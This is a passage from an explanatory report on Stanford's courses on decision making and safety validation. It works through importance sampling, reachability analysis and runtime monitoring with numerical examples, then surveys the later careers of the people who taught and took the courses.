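The density of a normal distribution falls exponentially with the squared distance from the mean. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distances add up to 100 in the first run and 10 in the second, so the second is $e^{(100-10)/2} = e^{45}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$, times as likely. An engineer could reasonably dismiss the first run, but the second shows that the aircraft can get too close without any unusual gust.

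Project 1 asks for the most likely failure for this reason. In autonomous driving, as Mengshoel, Saksena and colleagues point out, engineers can't eliminate failures completely, so they need to know which ones to expect. One method is to minimize

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \rho(f(\mathbf{x})) - \lambda\, p(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours likely disturbances. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search settles on a calm and very likely run in which nothing goes wrong. If it is too small, the search accepts freak gusts again.

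Finding a failing run doesn't explain why the system failed. The lecture on explainability uses the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, with a random disturbance at each of 40 steps, according to Summify's *Stanford AA228V I Validation of Safety Critical Systems I Explainability*, a machine-made summary of the recording. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much each disturbance mattered by averaging the effect of including it over all combinations of the others. With 40 disturbances there are $2^{40}$ combinations, so an exact answer would take about 1.1 trillion simulations. For a system this small, a plot of the policy's action in every state is more practical. In the lecture's example, the failures came when disturbances pushed the cart into states that the training data hardly covered.

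### How likely is a failure?

The most likely failure is a poor guide to how often failures happen, because many different runs can fail. In the gust example, the total has a standard deviation of about 15.8 metres and reaches −50 metres about once in 1,300 encounters. For a real system, we can't calculate the probability with a simple formula, so we have to estimate it from simulations.

A simpler case shows why that takes so much computation. Suppose a single disturbance $x$ follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails whenever $x$ exceeds 4. The true failure probability $P$ is about 3.2 in 100,000.

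Plain simulation draws $n$ values and takes the share that fail as its estimate. Each run either fails or doesn't, with variance $P(1-P)$, so the standard deviation of the share is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. Dividing by $P$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires $n = 100(1-P)/P$, or about 3.2 million runs. Only about 100 of them fail, so almost all the computing time goes into runs without a failure.

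Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then corrects for the change. Here $q$ can be a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half the runs fail. A failing run no longer counts as 1. It counts as the ratio of its density under the real distribution to its density under $q$:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

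A draw of 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a draw of 5 has a weight of 0.000006. Adding up the weights of the failing runs and dividing by $n$ gives an estimate of the failure probability that is correct on average, because the weights exactly cancel the change of distribution.

To find the number of runs, one needs the average squared weight, counting runs without a failure as zero. With $Z$ for a standard normal variable, this is

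$$\int_4^\infty \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = \int_4^\infty \frac{e^{16-(x+4)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = e^{16}\Pr(Z>8) \approx 5.53 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about $5.51P^2$. Subtracting the square of the mean, $P^2$, leaves a variance of $4.51P^2$ per run. The relative error after $n$ runs is therefore $\sqrt{4.51/n}$, which reaches 10% at about 450 runs. That is 7,000 times fewer than with plain simulation.

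The reduction in runs depends on choosing $q$ well. Centring it on 8 instead makes nearly every run fail, but most of those failures are so unlikely in reality that they get almost no weight, and the rare draws just above 4 dominate the estimate. The same calculation then gives about 1.1 million runs.

A more dangerous mistake is to miss a kind of failure. If the system also fails when $x$ is below −4, the true probability of failure doubles. Draws centred on 4 will practically never land there, so the estimate stays at half the true value, and the spread of the results doesn't reveal the error. Plain simulation would find both kinds of failure equally often.

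Real disturbances make this worse because they come in long sequences. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) observe that a system usually has far fewer kinds of failure than disturbances. They therefore build $q$ from several components that can cover different kinds of failure, and let each component vary mainly along a few directions. A full description of how 100 disturbances vary together takes 5,050 numbers, while one with three directions takes about 300. The program can therefore fit the smaller description using fewer failures.

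The speedup on full systems is much smaller than in the textbook case. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha tested an entire driving system, including its neural networks, in a highway scenario. Importance sampling made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation, which can still cut weeks of computing to days.

If plain simulation produces no failures, it still puts an upper limit on the failure probability $P$. The chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-P)^n$, which drops to 5% when $P$ is about $3/n$. So 3,000 clean runs rule out failure probabilities above roughly 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above one in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs. A guided search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because the search may have been poor. Stanford AI Lab lists this among the open problems.

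### Proving that a failure can't happen

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. Take a system with one state variable, which might be an aircraft's deviation from its intended path in some unit, and suppose it changes at each step according to

$$x' = 0.5x + w$$

The controller halves the deviation and a disturbance $w$ adds to it. Initially $x$ can be anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and $w$ is always in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The largest possible next value comes from the largest $x$ and the largest $w$, which gives $0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 = 0.6$. By symmetry the smallest is −0.6, so after one step $x$ must be in $[-0.6, 0.6]$. The next step gives $[-0.4, 0.4]$ and the one after that $[-0.3, 0.3]$. After $k$ steps the limits are

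$$\pm\,(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^k)$$

The interval keeps shrinking towards $[-0.2, 0.2]$. This proves that the deviation never exceeds 1, whatever the starting point, sequence of disturbances or length of time. Sampling can't prove this, because a million simulations would test only a million of infinitely many sequences. Hardly any would come close to the true limits, which requires an extreme start followed by extreme disturbances in the same direction.

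The proof needs a limit on the size of the disturbances. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so a reachability analysis of the earlier example would confirm that $x$ can exceed 4 but wouldn't show that this happens only 3 times in 100,000.

In larger systems the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so programs use a simpler set that is sure to contain it. Even in one dimension, this simpler set can be too large to be useful. If a program computes $x - 0.5x$ term by term, it treats the two appearances of $x$ as unrelated. From $[-1, 1]$ it gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$, but the true answer is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The larger interval contains every reachable state, so a safety proof based on it would be valid. But it grows by half at every step and soon includes bad states that the system can never reach. The analysis then can't be used to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.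 The volume that students estimate in Project 3 matters because, among sets that contain every reachable state, a smaller one rules out more unreachable states.

Another approach is to divide the state space into cells and work out which cells can lead to which. With 100 cells per variable, one aircraft with three coordinates and three speeds needs $10^{12}$ cells, and two aircraft need $10^{24}$. Mathematical analysis works for small neural networks, but Stanford AI Lab notes that it doesn't scale to the large ones used in practice.

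The validation method that gives the strongest result applies to the fewest systems. Corso and Katz argued at the University of Edinburgh's Governance Node Seminar that regulators should require a wide variety of validation techniques before certifying an autonomous system.

### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they analyze a model, which may differ from the real system. The error in the model can easily be larger than the errors the calculations reduce. In the example with the normal distribution, if the true standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 4.3 in 10,000, which is 13.5 times the estimate. A sampling error of 10% is small by comparison. The reachability proof is equally vulnerable to model error. If $x$ is 1 and a single disturbance of 0.7 occurs, the deviation becomes 1.2, a value the analysis had ruled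 out.

Kochenderfer acknowledged to Stanford HAI that a coarse model can make engineers "grossly underestimate or overestimate" a system's safety, and that simulation can do no more than help build a case that the system is safe. He recommends making simulations as realistic as possible and then starting with a limited deployment. He cites Waymo, the self-driving car service, which drove many miles in a few places such as San Francisco and can use what it learned there to correct its simulations before it expands.

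For the same reason, Stanford University's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* puts model fitting and model validation before any search for failures. Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that it matches recorded data. In one assignment from *Coding Lectures and Assignments for Stanford's AA120Q*, a related course on building trust in autonomy, students learn a model of how aircraft encounter each other. Validating a model means checking it against data, preferably data not used for fitting.

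This works better for ordinary conditions than for rare ones. With 1,000 recorded disturbances, one can estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, so an error of 20% would be obvious. But 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution would include, on average, only 0.03 values above 4. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether extreme disturbances are as rare as the model assumes, even though the failure probability depends on how rare they are.

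*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, ends with runtime monitoring, which deals with part of the remaining problem by checking the system while it operates. In the reachability example, a monitor can compute $w = x' - 0.5x$ after every step. If the deviation goes from 1 to 0.75, the disturbance was 0.25, which is outside the assumed limits, so the proof no longer applies. The system can then switch to a more cautious mode or alert a person. But the alarm comes only after the assumption has failed, and it helps only if there is a safe action and still time to take it. For example, a delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't.

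### The final project and the textbook

In winter 2026 the final project counted for 35% of the grade, as in AA228, but Stanford University divided it differently:

| Part | Due | Share of grade |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, up to two pages | 23 January | 5% |
| Status update, one page | 20 February | 5% |
| Recorded talk, two minutes | 13 March | 5% |
| Report, four to six pages | 13 March | 15% |
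| Reviews of two other reports | 20 March | 5% |

Students worked alone or in groups of up to four, applied a validation method to a system of their choice and measured how well it performed. They could use any programming language and existing software. The instructions strongly recommend choosing a system that already has a simulator, so that students don't spend 90% of their time building one.

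The report is marked out of 15 points. Stating the problem, stating the approach and justifying the approach are worth up to two points each, while the quantitative analysis and results are worth only one. This weighting is odd for a course about measuring how well systems work, although the six-page limit may leave little room for a large experiment.

*Algorithms for Validation*, which Kochenderfer wrote with Katz, Corso and Robert Moss, follows much the same order as the course. It starts with problem formulation, then covers falsification, failure probability, reachability for linear, nonlinear and discrete systems, and finally explainability and runtime monitoring. Like the 2022 textbook, it includes working code for the algorithms. The authors released a preprint in spring 2025, and MIT Press scheduled the 442-page hardback for about 10 November 2026.

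## Public materials and the later work of teachers and students

Anyone can learn most of what the two courses teach without paying, mainly because both textbooks are free PDFs. These are the main free materials:

| Material | Useful for |
|---|---|
| *Algorithms for Decision Making* (PDF) | Working through the AA228 syllabus, with exercises and code |
| *Algorithms for Validation* (PDF) | Working through the AA228V syllabus, with code |
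| AA228 problem session slides and notes | Practising for the kind of question in the quizzes |
| AA228 live notes | Seeing what the lecturer wrote in class, alongside the book |
| SISL's AA228 notebooks | Running course examples in Julia and changing them |
| AA228 project data files | Trying the two competitions |
| Julia Academy course | Learning to build and solve problems with POMDPs.jl |

The live notes leave out much of what happens in class, and according to Stanford University's *Notes*, they aren't adequate on their own for studying.

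Stanford streams and records every AA228 lecture, but the videos are harder to get because they are on Canvas, a course site that requires a login. Recordings of the weekly problem sessions are there too. Outsiders who want the lectures have to enrol through the Stanford Center for Professional Development.

For AA228V, at least the explainability lecture is probably public, since a website that summarizes videos has covered it. Sydney Katz gave a shorter introduction to validating AI systems on 7 October 2025, as a guest lecture in CS120, Stanford's introductory course on AI safety. The public course schedule links to slides and a recording (Stanford University, 2025).

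### POMDPs.jl and the Julia Academy course

POMDPs.jl is a Julia library that separates a decision problem from the method that solves it. A user describes the states, actions, observations and rewards once, and any compatible solver can use that description. To compare QMDP with POMCPOW on the robot vacuum, for example, a student changes only the solver and keeps the same description of the robot and the room. A companion package supplies common parts such as belief updates and simulators, according to the POMDPs.jl project page, and people can also define and solve problems from Python.

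Robert Moss, a former AA228 teaching assistant, made the Julia Academy course on POMDPs.jl, with videos and interactive notebooks. The syllabus in Class Central's *How to build and solve decision making problems using the POMDPs.jl ecosystem* starts with MDPs and POMDPs, then covers particle filtering (tracking a belief with sampled states), approximate methods, deep reinforcement learning, imitation learning and black-box validation. The course therefore covers some topics from both Stanford courses. But it has no unit on Bayesian networks, so it won't help with Project 1, and none on reachability analysis.

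Zachary Sunberg's *Curriculum Vitae* lists 33 direct contributors to POMDPs.jl, 44 packages that depend on it and about 430 downloads a month. Sunberg helped develop the library as one of Kochenderfer's doctoral students. The figures suggest a specialist tool with a real community around it, though they don't show how many users came through AA228.

### Use outside Stanford

Other teachers quickly adopted the 2015 textbook. A 2016 course schedule on Northeastern University's website assigns it for 12 of the 13 classes before the midterm exam. The class studied POMDPs before reinforcement learning, the reverse of the book's order. The class then covered general machine learning, mostly with a different textbook.

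Katie DC, in *Decision Making I*, a 2019 lecture at the University of Illinois, drew on the same book and on Kochenderfer's slides. One slide gives the size of the TCAS specification as 1,799 pages, 440 of them pseudocode. Another compares TCAS with ACAS X, the system that came out of the optimization approach:

| Outcome | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | 169 | 3 |
| Alerts | 994,317 | 690,406 |
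| Advisories strengthened | 40,470 | 92,946 |
| Advisories reversed | 197,315 | 9,569 |

ACAS X had 98% fewer near collisions and 31% fewer alerts. It strengthened its advisories more than twice as often, which would fit a system that starts with weak advisories and strengthens them only when necessary. The slide doesn't give the number of encounters or their source. If the encounters came from the same model the optimizer used, the comparison favours ACAS X.

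Sunberg created his own course on decision making under uncertainty at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2020. It typically has 30 to 50 students, and he publishes the materials and a companion software package. Each assignment includes an open-ended challenge that a program grades, according to pretalx's *Zachary Sunberg*, a conference talk page. In one challenge, students write a tree search planner that must choose each move within 100 milliseconds. The university listed him as the course's main instructor as recently as spring 2025.

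The newer validation book has had less time to spread. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a talk on 24 July 2025 at JuliaCon, the annual conference for Julia programmers, applied the book's methods to two aircraft on a collision course. Errors in the observations could cause the controller to make a bad manoeuvre. The talk followed the same steps as the AA228V projects and estimated the failure probability with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each new sample from the one before.

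The controller could be a neural network written in Python, so engineers wouldn't have to rewrite their system in Julia to test it. But the speaker was a doctoral student at SISL, and Sunberg also came from Kochenderfer's group, so in these two cases the methods spread through people from the laboratory as well as through free PDFs.

### The authors of the validation book

Moss knew Kochenderfer before Kochenderfer began his career at Stanford. In his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Moss thanks Kochenderfer for a decade of guidance that began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Moss spent seven years there on the core team that designed and validated ACAS X, according to *Valgo*, a company profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He later earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford.

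In the thesis, Moss tests a trajectory predictor from a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor converts a list of waypoints into straight segments and turns. A search program chooses the waypoints, runs the predictor and receives its reward only at the end, based on how severe and how likely the resulting failure is. One type of failure is a turn whose reported length differs from the length calculated from its angle and radius. Moss aimed to find likely failures so that developers could fix them before the software was used in flight.

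Anthony Corso was Kochenderfer's doctoral student. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) tested his methods on two grid worlds and two driving scenes, one with a pedestrian at a crosswalk and one with several cars at a T-junction. His program finds failures and uses signal temporal logic to describe the disturbances that cause them, so an engineer gets a general description as well as an example crash.

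Corso was then executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety from 2021 to 2024, according to his *Bio*. He is now chief technology officer of Terra AI, which he co-founded to develop decision tools for clean energy and mineral exploration. The company's work still involves decision making under uncertainty, but it isn't mainly about safety.

Katz earned her doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics with a thesis on safe machine learning. She had joined SISL by 2021, when Moss thanked her among its members, and later became a postdoctoral researcher there. In March 2022 she and Corso gave the seminar listed by the University of Edinburgh, using the example of a system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft on the ground. She co-wrote the AA228V textbook and lectured the course, so her tie to the teaching is the most direct of the three.

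### Valgo

Moss and Katz founded Valgo in 2025 with Jon Qian, an actuary who had spent more than 12 years in insurance leadership. Moss is chief executive and Katz is chief technology officer. The company aims to help insurers price insurance for autonomous trucks and robots. Car insurers can draw on more than 30 billion claims records, according to Y Combinator, but almost none exist for autonomous trucks and robots. Valgo therefore builds probabilistic models of routes, tasks and surroundings, and uses simulation results to estimate losses.

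This is close to Project 2 of AA228V, with a price attached. If simulations give a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash per delivery, and an average crash costs $200,000, the expected loss is $2 per delivery. But if failures are really 13.5 times as likely as estimated, as in the earlier example with the normal distribution, the expected loss is $27 per delivery, and an insurer charging a little over $2 would lose money quickly.

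Valgo is the clearest case of a business built on the course's subject matter. Its website, *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, lists the validation textbook and four research papers, including one on estimating failure probabilities with far fewer simulations than plain sampling needs. Neither the website nor the investor's profile compares an estimate with real insurance claims, so there is no public evidence yet that the insurance prices would be right.

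### Other doctoral students and a course paper

Sunberg finished his doctorate under Kochenderfer in 2018 with a thesis on safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles. He spent a year at the University of California, Berkeley, then became an assistant professor at Boulder in January 2020. Much of his research there is about planning for aircraft, robots and spacecraft.

Arec Jamgochian joined SISL in September 2018 and received his doctorate in June 2024. He was a teaching assistant for AA228 in autumn 2023 and head assistant for its two neighbouring courses, once for AA222 and twice for AA229. In summer 2019 he interned at the car alliance Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi, where he put POMDP decision making on an autonomous vehicle. That work contributed to a paper and several patents, according to his CV (Jamgochian, 2025). In August 2024 he joined Terra AI, Corso's company.

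Haruki Nishimura's course project grew into a research paper, though the course was AA222, not AA228. In spring 2020 he designed a "distributionally robust" controller, which plans for the worst case among a range of probability models instead of relying on a single one. The project won the course's best paper award, and Nishimura's *Side Projects* links to a paper with the complete version.

Nishimura's page also lists projects from four other Stanford courses, the earliest from winter 2016, so he had been doing graduate projects in robotics and control for four years before the AA222 paper. AA222 gave him a deadline and an audience for the idea, but it is unlikely to have taught him most of what he needed.

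### Aircraft safety and the safety of general AI models

Almost all the work described so far concerns machines that move, such as aircraft, cars and robots, though Corso and Jamgochian's current company works on natural resources. None of these people is known to have joined a company that builds general AI models or an organization that evaluates them. But they are the people with the best public records rather than a random sample, so other former students may well have done so.

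The two fields have some links. CS120 deals largely with language models: how to train them on human preferences, how attackers get around their safeguards, and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its 2025 schedule included Katz's lecture and guest lectures by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Transluce, an organization that studies how AI models behave. Katz had also lectured on validation the year before, according to the schedule from Stanford University (2024), and Moss had spoken about decision making for safety-critical applications. Students who came for language models thus heard about the methods of AA228V. The lectures don't show that Katz or Moss researched language models themselves. Stanford University's *Our People*, the staff list of the Center for AI Safety, gives their fields as verification and risk assessment of autonomous systems.

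Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, lists Kochenderfer as the leader of a project to build an automated framework for evaluating the safety of large language models. Some of the course's ideas should carry over, such as searching for failures and estimating how often they happen. Specifying what counts as a failure is harder, because a program can easily measure whether two aircraft came within 50 metres of each other but can't easily determine whether an answer misled someone.

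### Did the courses train these people?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) makes the strongest public claim, listing both AA228 and AA228V among courses that "form a pipeline that trains the next generation of AI safety researchers". But the document is a brochure for prospective corporate members, who would pay $50,000 to $300,000 a year, with access to recruitment starting at $150,000. It doesn't say how many students took the courses or where they went afterwards.

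The careers above are weak evidence for the claim. Moss had already spent years on collision avoidance when he arrived at Stanford. Corso, Sunberg and Jamgochian each did a doctorate with Kochenderfer, which involves years of research, close supervision and joint papers. A one-term course is a small part of that. Katz and Moss also taught or assisted, so their careers are better evidence of who delivers the courses than of what students get from them.

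Jamgochian's internship is perhaps the best evidence of a direct effect. He lists decision making among his graduate courses and applied POMDPs to a real vehicle within a year of arriving. If he took AA228 in his first autumn, he used its central method almost immediately. But he joined the laboratory the same month he started at Stanford, so it is hard to separate what he learned in class from what he learned there.

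Self-selection makes the course's effect on later careers even harder to measure, because a student who already wants to build autonomous vehicles is more likely to choose AA228 and might have gone into the field without it. Measuring the effect would require comparing students who took the course with similar students who didn't. A count of students' later careers would at least show how common the successes are, but neither Stanford's course pages nor the brochure provides one. Students can choose to write a conference-ready paper, but they don't have to submit it, so that option doesn't provide a count either.

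The AA228 course page gives no enrolment figures, but it includes an invitation for students to join a study by a research group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. The group analyses students' quizzes and the reflections they write to earn back points. The study could show whether revising mistakes helps students learn the material, but it won't track their later careers.
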